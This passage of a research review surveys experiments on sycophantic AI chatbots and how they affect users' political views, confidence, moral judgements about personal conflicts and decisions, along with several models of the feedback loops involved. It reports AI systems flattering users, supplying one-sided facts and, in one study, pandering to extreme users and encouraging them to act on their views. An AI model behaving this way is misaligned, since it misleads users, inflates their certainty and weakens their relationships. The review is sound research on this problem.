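The second experiment had 1,019 participants and used the newer GPT-5 for conversations about abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Across all three experiments, agreeing chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeing ones had the opposite effect. People who talked with agreeing chatbots also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though the conversations were about politics. This effect may depend on the setting.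 *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeing assistant with a neutral one over three weeks of personal advice and found no such inflation.

### One-sided facts and validation

An agreeing chatbot usually both praises the user's view and supplies facts that support it. The third political experiment separated the two, with 1,183 participants and chatbots based on GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. Some agreeing and disagreeing chatbots provided facts, and others only validated or disagreed. With a supporter of gun control, for example, an agreeing chatbot that used facts might cite research linking background checks to fewer deaths, while one that didn't might call the user's position thoughtful and compassionate.

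When the chatbots provided facts, people who talked with the agreeing one ended up more extreme than people who talked with the disagreeing one. When the chatbots provided no facts, Iyer reports, the two groups did not differ in extremity. Validation instead explained how much people enjoyed the conversation. Removing the validation but keeping the one-sided facts would therefore probably make a chatbot less enjoyable but no less persuasive.

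This fits the models in which users treat each reply as evidence, since one-sided facts, unlike praise, look like evidence about gun control. The averaging rule fits less well because it predicts that bare disagreement should draw people toward the middle and leave them less extreme than bare agreement would.

The experiment compares facts that support the user's view with facts that oppose it, so some of the difference could come from opposing facts making people more moderate. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much supportive facts alone make people more extreme.

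### A puzzle about numbers

Political questions have no agreed answer, so it is hard to tell whether a rise in certainty is a mistake. Batista and Griffiths used a puzzle that does have an answer, introduced by the psychologist Peter Wason in 1960. A player sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to work out the rule behind them. Many players guess "even numbers rising by two" and test the guess with a sequence such as 8-10-12. That sequence fits the rule, so they become more confident. But Wason's rule was "increasing numbers", and a player could have learned more by trying 1-2-3, which doesn't fit the guess.

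In Batista and Griffiths' version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied the new sequences. Each of the 557 participants saw 2-4-6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely the guess was to be correct. The chatbot then showed another sequence, and the participant guessed and rated again. The game ended after a third sequence and a third guess, and took the median participant about five minutes.

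The researchers assigned each participant to one of five chatbots. The examples in the table are for someone who guesses that the numbers increase by two.

| Chatbot | Sequences it showed | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Even numbers from a prepared list, whatever the guess | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | Even numbers that broke the guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | Its own choice, with enthusiastic praise | 11.8% |
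| Confirming | Even numbers that fit the guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Default | Its own choice | 5.9% |

Between the first guess and the last, participants' confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 points with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 points with the random one. Among participants who never found the rule, those with the confirming chatbot still became 10.5 points more confident.

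A sensible person could easily mistake chosen examples for random ones. The ten even numbers from 2 to 20 make 1,000 possible sequences of three if numbers can repeat, and only eight of these rise by two each time. If 8-10-12 is a random example of the rule, it is 125 times as likely under "even numbers rising by two" as under "even numbers", and the player should become much more confident in the narrower rule. But if the chatbot picked 8-10-12 because it fit the player's guess, it is no evidence for that guess. Batista and Griffiths' mathematical model describes a user who makes this mistake.

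Random sequences helped more than sequences designed to contradict the guess. A random sequence such as 40-12-26 rules out almost every narrow guess, while 2-8-14 may only lead a player to another narrow guess, such as "numbers rising by six". The discovery rate was 14.1% with the disconfirming chatbot and 8.4% with the confirming one, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives much stronger evidence about confidence than about discovery.

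Some participants left before giving a final confidence rating, including 16.1% of the random group and 1.8% of the confirming group. This uneven dropout could have distorted the averages, but not by enough to explain a difference of more than 60 points.

### What the default chatbot did in the puzzle

The default chatbot's results were similar to those of the chatbot told to confirm guesses. Batista and Griffiths call the two statistically equivalent, but their test of discovery rates allowed a difference of almost 12 percentage points in either direction, which is large when both rates are below 10%. A safer conclusion is that the default chatbot was much less helpful than random sequences.

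Of roughly 100 people in each group, about 12 found the rule with the chatbot that praised them and about six found it with the default chatbot. With counts this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give no sign that praise itself prevented people from finding the rule. This is consistent with the political experiment on facts and validation.

The default chatbot may have confirmed people's guesses without responding to them. The obvious way to continue 2-4-6 is 8-10-12, and a chatbot that gave everyone this answer would confirm many guesses. Players would be just as misled, but there would be no feedback loop, because the chatbot's output would not depend on what they believed. Batista and Griffiths suggest several other explanations, including that models treat a stated guess as a request for supporting examples and that training has rewarded agreement.

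The experiment also had no group that played without a chatbot, so the 5.4-point rise in confidence might have come just from thinking about a guess for longer. Since people have little reason to care about a rule for three numbers, the results may not apply to beliefs they have held for years. Batista and Griffiths note that such beliefs could be harder to shift, but that models might also be more agreeable about sensitive subjects because developers have trained them to avoid giving offense.

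### Conflicts with friends and family

Cheng and colleagues studied a belief that people do care about, whether they behaved well in a conflict. Their three experiments had 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole. The researchers chose dilemmas in which Reddit users had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not.

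In one dilemma, the writer's wife is six weeks pregnant, and the writer tells the family at Christmas, three weeks after a sister-in-law's miscarriage. The sister-in-law finds out and cries for the rest of the gathering. Some participants read a reply saying the writer wasn't in the wrong, because it is natural to share happy news with family. Others read one saying the writer had been insensitive and should have waited.

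In the third experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight turns. The researchers accepted only people who remembered something very similar to one of four fairly mild situations, such as leaving a sibling out of a party. They instructed the agreeing chatbot to treat the user's conduct as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the disapproving one to treat it as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They told both to be polite and empathetic.

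Afterward, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been. They also rated how willing they were to repair the relationship by apologizing, doing something to make things better, or changing something about themselves. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were when the assistant agreed than when it disapproved.

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
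|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the reply's supposed source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants with imagined conflicts also wrote a message to the other person. They apologized or admitted fault in 75% of messages after the assistant disapproved and 50% after it agreed. The messages add to the ratings by showing what people would say to the other person, though that person is fictional.

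The effects were much smaller for real conflicts. People discussing their own lives know things the chatbot doesn't, and they have usually formed some opinion before they start typing. In an imagined conflict, the chatbot's reply may be the only judgement a participant has heard.

Two obvious remedies did not reduce the effects. A neutral, machine-like reply influenced people's judgements as much as a warm one that began "Hey there". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI did not weaken its influence either, although they trusted it less than the same reply attributed to a person.

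### Agreement against neutrality

The conflict experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from each. People who discussed a real conflict might have rated themselves 4.7 without any chatbot, in which case agreement raised the rating to 5.2 and disapproval lowered it to 4.2. It is also possible that one of the chatbots caused the whole difference.

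The first political experiment had a control group, so it does allow this calculation. Its agreeing and disagreeing chatbots left people 4.96 points apart in extremity, and agreement accounted for 2.68 of those points, or 54%. If the same proportion applied to real conflicts, agreement would account for about 0.56 of the 1.04 points. This is only an illustration, since people may react more strongly to criticism of their conduct than to criticism of their politics.

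Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison. They found that people often interpreted supposedly neutral replies as approval. If a user describes excluding a sibling from a party and the chatbot responds with planning tips, the user may reasonably conclude that it sees nothing wrong. Comparing agreement with replies like this would understate the influence of agreement.

Ibrahim and colleagues, who included Cheng and Lee, used a neutral chatbot instructed to present several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. In an additional experiment with 1,099 participants, discussing a conflict once with an agreeing chatbot did not make people blame the other person more than discussing it with the neutral one did. It did not make them less willing to consider that person's perspective either.

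This null result does not directly contradict the earlier results, because the experiments measured different things. A participant can feel more justified in skipping a sibling's invitation without blaming the sibling for being hurt. But it weakens one explanation for them, Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that agreement makes people less willing to apologize by focusing their attention on themselves. In their live chats, the agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective in fewer than 10% of its replies, and the disapproving one did so much more often. The null result suggests that the disapproving chatbot may have made people more considerate, and that the agreeing one may have changed little.

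Agreement did have some effects compared with neutrality. In another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a chatbot and then rated the support they had received. Ratings for confidence and clarity about what to do next were 0.39 standard deviations higher with the agreeing chatbot than with the neutral one. Ratings for practical advice and new perspectives were not significantly higher.

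A further experiment with 592 people found that those who had talked with the agreeing chatbot felt 0.26 standard deviations more strongly that they had discussed the problem enough. They also expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. If this makes people less likely to ask anyone else, they lose a source of correction that most of the mathematical models leave out. But the experiment measured people's expectations, not whether they went on to have the conversation.

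### How the agreeing chatbot compares with ordinary models

An experiment with a chatbot told to agree is more informative about everyday use if ordinary models behave similarly. In a study by Cheng and colleagues, 11 models affirmed users' actions at a rate 49 percentage points higher than humans did. The study reports this as "49% more often than humans", which sounds like about one and a half times as often.

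On general requests for advice, human replies that took a clear side affirmed the user 39% of the time. The 11 models in Cheng and colleagues' preprint did so 77% to 94% of the time, averaging about 87%, which is 48 percentage points above the human rate. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* likewise reports that the models were 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate.

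The overall figure of 49% also includes the Reddit posts (Stanford University, 2026). The researchers had selected posts whose writers the community blamed, so the human rate for these posts was zero. The models affirmed the writer in 51% of cases. A percentage increase from zero cannot be calculated, so the combined figure makes sense only in percentage points.

These rates also leave out most of the replies to requests for advice. Depending on the model, between 57% and 86% of replies were neutral or only implied approval, and the researchers excluded them because human raters could not reliably tell those two kinds apart. Across all replies, GPT-4o explicitly affirmed the user in 19% and people did so in 12%. One model, Mistral-7B, was below the human rate, at 11%. A user who asks for advice is much less likely to receive explicit approval than the main figures suggest, though an answer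 that simply helps with a bad plan may have a similar effect.

Cheng and colleagues checked whether their agreeing chatbot was realistic by giving GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from the live chat and asking for the next reply. Both models endorsed users' actions about as often as the agreeing chatbot did. This is good evidence that an ordinary assistant of the time would have taken the user's side in these conflicts. But participants did not talk with an ordinary assistant, so the study did not measure its effect on them.

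In the political experiment, by contrast, ordinary GPT-4o did not have the agreeing chatbot's effect on the extremity of users' views. The subject may explain the difference. When a user describes a quarrel, the model has little information beyond that user's account. For a topic like gun control, its training data contains many arguments on both sides, and its replies may include some from each.

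### Trust in the chatbot that agrees

In all of these studies that measured preference, people preferred agreement. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated agreeing replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. In two of the experiments, their trust in the chatbot's competence and integrity was also 6% to 9% higher when it agreed. Participants also said they were more willing to use the agreeing chatbot again.

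Such results could reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a fondness for agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues addressed this by having 500 people talk briefly, in random order, with unlabelled agreeing, neutral and challenging chatbots. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeing chatbot, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to mention objective advice. Most people therefore seem to like agreement itself, at least in short conversations.

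In the political experiments, participants saw chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and chatbots that disagreed as highly biased. The spirals in the Bayesian models depend on this kind of trust in a chatbot that agrees. The participants may even have discounted the wrong chatbot, treating unwelcome facts as slanted and welcome ones as balanced, which would be a form of biased assimilation.

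The results of the conflict experiments are less clear. Participants in the live chat wrote freely about their impressions, and Cheng and colleagues found that 7% described the agreeing chatbot as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% for the disapproving one. In the experiment that varied the supposed source, agreement had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. However, the researchers did not control whether people saw the adviser that way, and some may have called it objective because it had already persuaded them.

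### Position, certainty and the missing second conversation

Certainty seems to change more easily than position. In the first political experiment, agreement raised certainty by 4.04 points and extremity by 2.68. In the number puzzle, people who used the confirming chatbot grew more confident, though fewer than one in ten found the rule. The scales may explain part of the difference, because someone who already rates their support for gun control at 98 can hardly become more extreme but can still become more certain. A point on one scale also may not represent the same amount of change as a point on the other.

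None of these experiments tested entrenchment, but the political ones included a disagreeing chatbot that could provide the counter-evidence for such a test. It made people 2.28 points less extreme when they had not talked with an agreeing chatbot first. A smaller effect on people who had just spent ten minutes with an agreeing chatbot would be evidence that agreement makes beliefs harder to change.

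A feedback loop also requires the chatbot to respond to changes in the user. In the political and conflict experiments, the instructions fixed the chatbot's stance from the first reply. They required it to support hesitant users just as it supported committed ones, so users could not get much more agreement by becoming more certain. The confirming chatbot in the number puzzle adapted to each new guess, so that experiment is the closest of these to a loop, but the chatbot had only two chances to adapt before the game ended.

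The experiments measured people's views right after the conversation, when any effect is likely to be strongest, so they can't show how much of the change would last until the next conversation.

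## Experiments comparing ordinary assistants with no assistant

Most people use assistants that have not been instructed to agree with them. To measure how these assistants affect users' views, researchers have to compare users with similar people who had no assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann ran the broadest experiment of this kind and found that ordinary assistants bring the views of people with opposite leanings closer together, even though the assistants mostly give arguments for whatever the user already favors.

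### Thirty decisions with and without a chat

Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults in March 2026. Each made ten decisions, drawn at random from a set of 30. The researchers had taken the set from an earlier study so that they couldn't pick tasks to suit a particular result. In one task, participants split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. In others, they decided how much of $3 to give a stranger, forecast a company's earnings, or rated a policy that would raise incomes but cause inflation. Most of the tasks involved real money.

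Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning, for example toward savings or stocks. They then decided without a chat, after talking with an ordinary assistant, or after talking with a more sycophantic one. Every participant went through all three conditions in random order. Both assistants ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and they differed only in an extra instruction telling the sycophantic one to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide." The conversations lasted about three minutes.

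The ordinary assistant was clearly sycophantic. Of the arguments it raised, 62% supported the participant's leaning and 38% opposed it. But it often did more than agree. One participant who leaned toward savings said that a 15% fall in the stock fund would bother them. The assistant said that savings suited their comfort level, then suggested putting a fifth of the money in the fund anyway. The participant liked the idea and invested $200.

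### How the gap changed

To measure divergence, Conlon and Schwardmann compare the average choices of people who leaned opposite ways. Suppose that without a chat, people leaning toward stocks invest $700 and people leaning toward savings invest $300, a gap of $400. After talking with the assistant, they invest $660 and $340, a gap of $320. The divergence is the change in the gap, −$80, and the minus sign means that the gap has shrunk.

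The tasks use different units, so the researchers divide each result by the standard deviation of choices among people who had no chat. If that standard deviation is $400, the −$80 result becomes −0.2 standard deviations.

The real result was close to this example. Without a chat, the two sides were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary assistant reduced the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The estimates pointed toward convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks. Only one task, about how much people would pay for coffee, showed even marginally significant divergence.

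| Change compared with no chat, in standard deviations | Ordinary assistant | More sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between opposite-leaning people's choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap in their confidence that the right answer was on the side they leaned toward | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Certainty about the final choice, in tasks with no correct answer | +0.13 | +0.20 |
| Size of errors, in tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |

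The 0.22 estimate probably overstates the convergence. Three tasks offered only two options, such as cooperating with a partner or not. If nearly everyone who leans toward cooperating would cooperate anyway, almost any change of mind, even a careless one, narrows the gap. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in these tasks with participants' certainty about them, the estimate fell to 0.14 but remained statistically significant.

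The more sycophantic assistant raised the share of supporting arguments to 77% and removed nearly all of the convergence. Sycophancy therefore pushes people apart, as critics say, but even this assistant did not leave them further apart than having no assistant did. The remaining change of −0.03 could be due to chance, and the margin of error rules out divergence of more than about 0.04 standard deviations.

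With the more sycophantic assistant, people on opposite sides became more confident that the right answer was on their own side, although their choices were no further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann attribute the convergence mainly to information. Choices converged more when the assistant stated more checkable facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. They did not converge more in longer conversations, which suggests that extra time to think was not the cause. The share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did, much as one-sided facts mattered more than validation in the political experiments. These correlations within the experiment are weaker evidence than the comparison between assistants.

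The convergence also fits the averaging rule, because someone who has thought only of reasons to save hears something new when 38% of the assistant's arguments are against saving.

### What researchers had expected

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment and all 30 tasks to 249 researchers and asked them to predict the result. Most (84.7%) correctly expected the ordinary assistant to be sycophantic, and 82.3% expected it to make choices diverge. Economists and computer scientists gave similar answers, as did junior and senior researchers.

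Only 2.4% correctly predicted both that the ordinary assistant would bring choices together and that more sycophancy would push them apart. Most of those who expected convergence thought flattery would backfire by making people suspicious. If it had, the more sycophantic assistant should have produced more convergence, but it produced less.

The survey asked about sycophancy just before it asked about divergence, which may have led some respondents to expect a larger effect. Even so, the experts expected divergence after reading descriptions of the tasks, which helps answer the objection that the tasks were a poor place to look for it.

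### Other models and the demand for flattery

GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 might be less sycophantic than most models, so Conlon and Schwardmann sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 others from 17 companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments on average. About three-quarters were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary assistant, and all were less sycophantic than the assistant given the extra instruction. The researchers found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024.

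Bhattacharjee and colleagues found almost no sycophancy in some models, but they counted only agreement with claims that needed correction. A model can refuse to endorse a false claim and still give more reasons for a user's plan than against it. Nobody made decisions with the help of the 102 models, so the idea that these models would affect people in the same way is an inference.

Participants did not prefer the more sycophantic assistant. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Participants chose to use the same chatbot again about 65% of the time, and the extra sycophancy lowered this figure by 1.5 percentage points, a marginally significant difference. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that market forces are not pushing companies toward more sycophantic models. Their evidence comes from people with a decision to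 make, often for money, who had good reason to want useful advice. Someone who has just quarreled with a friend may want something other than useful advice from an assistant.

The experiment also gives no sign that frequent users are more at risk. The ordinary assistant reduced the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly, compared with 0.10 among people who used it less.

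### A model of users who expect flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann explain their results with a model in which users discount the flattery they expect. Two users want to choose the best value of some quantity, and they start with different estimates of it, μ₁ (the higher) and μ₂. The assistant has its own imperfect estimate, s. It balances pleasing each user against reporting what it knows accurately, so it shifts its advice toward each user's leaning by an amount β, recommending s + β to the first user and s − β to the second.

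Users can't observe β, but they know its average, β̄, and correct for it. Each then moves to a weighted average of their own estimate and the corrected advice. If w is the weight on the advice, the gap between the two users changes by

w × [2(β − β̄) − (μ₁ − μ₂)]

Suppose two users would invest $700 and $300 on their own. The assistant's estimate is $500, but it flatters each user by moving its recommendation $50 toward their figure, so it recommends $550 to the first and $450 to the second. Both users expect $50 of flattery, so both correctly infer the $500 estimate. With w = 0.2, they invest $660 and $340. If the flattery rose to $100 and they expected $100, they would invest the same amounts. But if it rose to $150 while they still expected $50, they would infer estimates of $600 and $400, and invest $680 and $320.

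The model therefore accounts for both main findings. Familiar flattery doesn't stop choices from converging, while an unusually flattering assistant weakens the convergence.

However, users could converge even if they did not recognize the flattery. If the two users in the example took the advice at face value, they would invest $670 and $330, closer together than their own $700 and $300. They would move apart only if the assistant recommended more than $700 to one and less than $300 to the other.

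Conlon and Schwardmann take the smaller convergence among infrequent users as a sign that these users underestimate the flattery. If that were the whole explanation, infrequent users should also have converged less than frequent users with the more sycophantic assistant, and by the same margin. But the change with that assistant was −0.03 in both groups. Frequent users may instead give more weight to an assistant's advice, since they also found it more useful. A higher w in the formula increases convergence with the ordinary assistant but makes little difference when the part in brackets is close to zero. The estimates for the two groups are too imprecise to rule out either explanation.

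People discount advice when they think it slants against them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans discussed with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. ChatGPT's corrections were less persuasive if participants had first read that it was politically biased. But users in Conlon and Schwardmann's model have to discount advice that slants in their favor. Participants in the political experiments by Rathje and colleagues saw agreeing chatbots as unbiased, which suggests that many people don't do this.

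### Why a suspicious user can still go wrong

In the model by Chandra and colleagues, at some levels of sycophancy, users who know that a chatbot may be sycophantic are still more likely to become convinced of a falsehood than users of an honest chatbot. Both models assume rational users who suspect flattery, so their different conclusions must come from other assumptions.

In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, flattery adds a fixed amount to an honest estimate, so a user who knows the amount can subtract it to recover the estimate. In Chandra and colleagues' model, a sycophantic reply replaces the fact that the chatbot would otherwise have reported, so the user can give the reply less weight but cannot recover the fact.

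Of the two models, only Chandra and colleagues' contains a feedback loop, because its users talk for 100 rounds and early misleading replies can lead to more misleading replies. In Conlon and Schwardmann's model, users state a leaning once and receive one message.

Finally, the two papers report different quantities. Conlon and Schwardmann calculate the average change in the gap for users who know how sycophantic assistants usually are. Chandra and colleagues count the conversations that end with the user nearly certain of something false, at each level of sycophancy. Both results could hold if one user in 100 became completely convinced of a falsehood and the rest became slightly better informed. Conlon and Schwardmann's model is closer to a three-minute chat about savings, while Chandra and colleagues' is closer to weeks of conversation about a single suspicion.

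### A spoken conversation about feminism

*The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) examined views on feminism, a more divisive subject than how to split $1,000 in an experiment. The researchers asked 616 people in the UK to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had "not gone far enough" or had "gone too far". Some participants then spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. One version of the assistant had no assigned stance, and the other two had instructions to maintain opposing positions. A control group recorded a short statement of their views without talking to an AI.

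Compared with the control group, people who spoke with the assistant that had no assigned stance moved 0.37 points toward the view that feminism has not gone far enough. The assistant told to hold that view moved people 0.96 points in the same direction, while the one told to argue that feminism had gone too far moved them only 0.38 points the other way. Frantzi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o already leaned toward "not far enough", although they note that good arguments for the opposite view may be harder to find.

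An assistant that only mirrored its users couldn't have produced this shift. People who initially disagreed with the assistant moved toward it the most. Two people who started five points apart ended up about 0.6 points closer together than they would have in the control group. People already at the "not far enough" end of the scale had no room to move further, but the results were largely the same when the researchers excluded extreme opinions. With a mirroring assistant, nobody would have moved under the averaging rule. Under biased assimilation, feminists would have become more feminist and critics more critical. The average could still have shifted toward "not far enough" if most participants were feminists to begin with, but critics would have moved away from it.

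Frantzi and colleagues counted a conversation as sycophantic if the assistant reinforced the user's opinion and avoided any real challenge, including by softening its disagreement until it had little force. For the assistant with no assigned stance, 98% of conversations met this definition. In 73% of them, the assistant also introduced facts or examples that the user had not mentioned. The assistant could therefore validate what people said while giving them reasons to think something slightly different.

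Sycophancy was not associated with opinion change, but it was associated with how much people enjoyed the conversation and how far they felt the assistant agreed with them. This is weak evidence that sycophancy doesn't change opinions, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic. The margin of error was about half a point either way, larger than the 0.37-point shift itself. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random, so conversations with and without it may have differed in other ways.

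### Do ordinary chatbots moderate political views?

A chatbot that is slightly left of center will draw conservatives toward the middle, but it may draw moderates to the left, so moving toward a chatbot's leaning doesn't always make people more moderate. AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias* describes an experiment in which people read summaries written by GPT-4o. Summaries with a liberal slant moved readers of every ideology slightly in a liberal direction. Summaries with a conservative slant had a significant effect only on conservatives, who moved further to the right.

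*Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, by the *Financial Times* columnist Burn-Murdoch, makes the broadest case that chatbots moderate people's views. He used tens of thousands of responses to questions about policy and society to test how the most popular chatbots shape political conversations, and found that all of them nudge people away from the most extreme positions. UnHerd (2026) objected to his methods and called the analysis "at best, questionable".

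*AI Pandering*, a study with simulated users, found nearly the opposite. Language models played people with various political views and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with chatbots, without stating their ideology. In 60–90% of the conversations, the chatbots moved toward the user's initial viewpoint. They adapted most to users with extreme views, and sometimes encouraged them to act on those views. The study shows that chatbots can pander over several turns on political subjects, but it can't show how this affects people's opinions, because its users were simulated.

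*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that political positions on Reddit grew further apart in the three months after ChatGPT's release than they had over the corresponding period in 2021, while hostility between the two sides did not increase. This comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of other changes between the two periods. Randomized experiments are better evidence of a conversation's effect. So far, those with ordinary assistants have found either convergence, as in the decision tasks and the conversations about feminism, or no significant change in extremity, as with ordinary GPT-4o in the gun control experiment.

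### Conspiracy beliefs and counter-evidence

Even if an assistant strengthens a belief, good evidence against the belief may still weaken it. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested this with 2,193 Americans who each named a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. Their average confidence in these theories was about 81 on a scale from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued against each theory, using evidence chosen to answer each person's reasons.

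In one experiment, people's confidence in their theory fell by 10.9 points. In another, it fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points in a control group that talked with the chatbot about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. Of those who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. But most people still believed their theory afterward.

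Costello and colleagues then varied the treatment to see which parts mattered. Neither telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds nor presenting the exchange as a debate made a detectable difference. A single tailored message instead of a conversation lowered confidence by 11.8 points. But when the chatbot had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument, confidence fell by only 3.8 points, even though the chatbot told them the theory was false.

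Confidence also fell among the fifth of participants who had been most certain. Among people who called the theory very important to their view of the world, it fell by about 8 points in the versions that used evidence. In the experiment with a control group, the effect was 9.8 points for these people and 14.7 for everyone else, a difference that could be due to chance. People whose friends and family shared the belief still responded to the evidence. People who considered the counterarguments they had heard before weak responded somewhat less.

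These results make it unlikely that strong beliefs are generally immune to evidence. But they don't show whether an agreeing assistant makes beliefs more resistant to evidence, because participants didn't talk with one first. Costello and colleagues also instructed their chatbot to argue against the belief. An assistant without that instruction might present the same facts or might adapt to the user, as the chatbots in *AI Pandering* did.

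### Beliefs people care about

Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on beliefs tied to people's identity. Many of their participants had probably formed their leaning only a minute earlier and had little reason to defend it. The tasks closest to identity-related beliefs were those with a moral or social side, such as giving money to a stranger. The ordinary assistant reduced the gap in these tasks by 0.07 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.14. This result doesn't differ significantly from those for other tasks, but it is also compatible with the gap widening slightly.

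The conversations about feminism are better evidence, because participants cared about the subject and their views still converged. But they involved only one topic and one model, and the model had its own leaning. When an assistant has no leaning and few facts to offer, such as on whether the user's sister was being unfair, there may be nothing to bring people with opposing views closer together. Cheng and colleagues studied conflicts like this, but did not include a group without an assistant.

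### Choosing the subject

Outside experiments, people choose what to ask an assistant about, and they may choose the beliefs they most want confirmed. Conlon and Schwardmann tested a limited form of this by asking participants, before each decision, whether they would rather talk to an AI about that task or a later task. The ordinary assistant reduced the gap by 0.20 standard deviations whether or not people had wanted to discuss the task. Participants were more eager to use AI for complex tasks and tasks with correct answers, and less eager to use it for moral ones.

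Choosing among assigned tasks is still very different from raising a worry of one's own. The experiment also supplied an opening message, which only 14% of participants edited. The message used tentative phrases such as "I'm leaning toward keeping more in savings", and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that models agree less with users who seem open to disagreement. The same assistant might have given fewer opposing arguments to someone who opened with "I've decided that stocks are a scam."

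### Three minutes on each question

Short exposure is a more serious limitation. Participants in the decision experiment used an assistant six or seven times in about an hour. The convergence was similar in the first five tasks (0.18) and the last five (0.24), so the assistant didn't become more dangerous as participants got used to it over that hour. But every conversation was about a new subject, so the assistant never agreed with the same leaning for more than a few minutes.

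The effects of a single conversation can last. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that chatbots designed to persuade people reduced polarization over immigration and the war in Ukraine, and in one experiment the effect lasted a month. If the effects of sycophantic conversations lasted as long, even small effects could add up.

A feedback loop seems most likely to begin with confidence. The more sycophantic assistant made people surer of their own side, and people who are surer may get more agreement the next time they raise the subject.

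## Studies of repeated use over weeks

If agreement creates a feedback loop, its effects should grow as people keep using an assistant. In several studies that followed users for three or four weeks, people became more attached to assistants and more willing to take personal problems to them, but showed no sign of growing steadily more certain of their views. However, none of these studies had people repeatedly discuss the same belief with an assistant that agreed with it.

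### What build-up would look like

Suppose one group uses an assistant that agrees with them, a second group uses a neutral one, and everyone rates their certainty after each session. If the first group is 4 points more certain than the second after the first session and still 4 points more certain after the twelfth, agreement has an effect, but the effect isn't growing. If it were growing, the gap would widen, for example from 4 points to 5 to 6, and the slope across sessions would differ between the groups. An equal rise in both groups wouldn't be evidence of a growing effect, because people may become more certain from thinking about their problems.

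The growth may also stop early, because effects can fade between sessions. If each session adds 4 points and half of the accumulated gain remains by the next, a study that surveyed people after every fourth session would record gaps of 7.5, 8 and 8, which look like a constant effect. Researchers therefore need measurements from the first few sessions as well as the later ones.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of differing slopes. Its 2,028 British participants talked with a Llama model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warm, humorous and self-disclosing, which they call "relationship-seeking", and others cold and formal.

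After the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder versions on a 100-point scale. That rating then fell by 0.17 points per session while the rating for the colder versions rose by 0.19, so by the twentieth session the gap was about 4 points. The sadness people felt when conversations ended rose by 1.92 points per week on average, and it rose faster with more relationship-seeking models. Most of this rise came in the last week, so it may have been a reaction to the upcoming loss of access. Relationship-seeking also differs from sycophancy, since a warm model can still disagree.

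### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the closest test of an agreeing assistant over time. They recruited 1,400 American adults and analyzed data from 1,364. One group used no assistant and only answered surveys at the start and end. The other participants each had 12 conversations over three weeks with an agreeing, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. For the neutral version, a second step removed validating language from GPT-4o's replies. The challenging version was given a hidden exchange in which the user asked it to point out flaws and contradictions.

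Participants picked the topic of each conversation from a list of 16. Every topic involved something potentially unwise that the participant had done or was considering, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose these topics because uncritical agreement could do harm, which should have made differences between the assistants easier to detect. The assistants had no record of earlier conversations.

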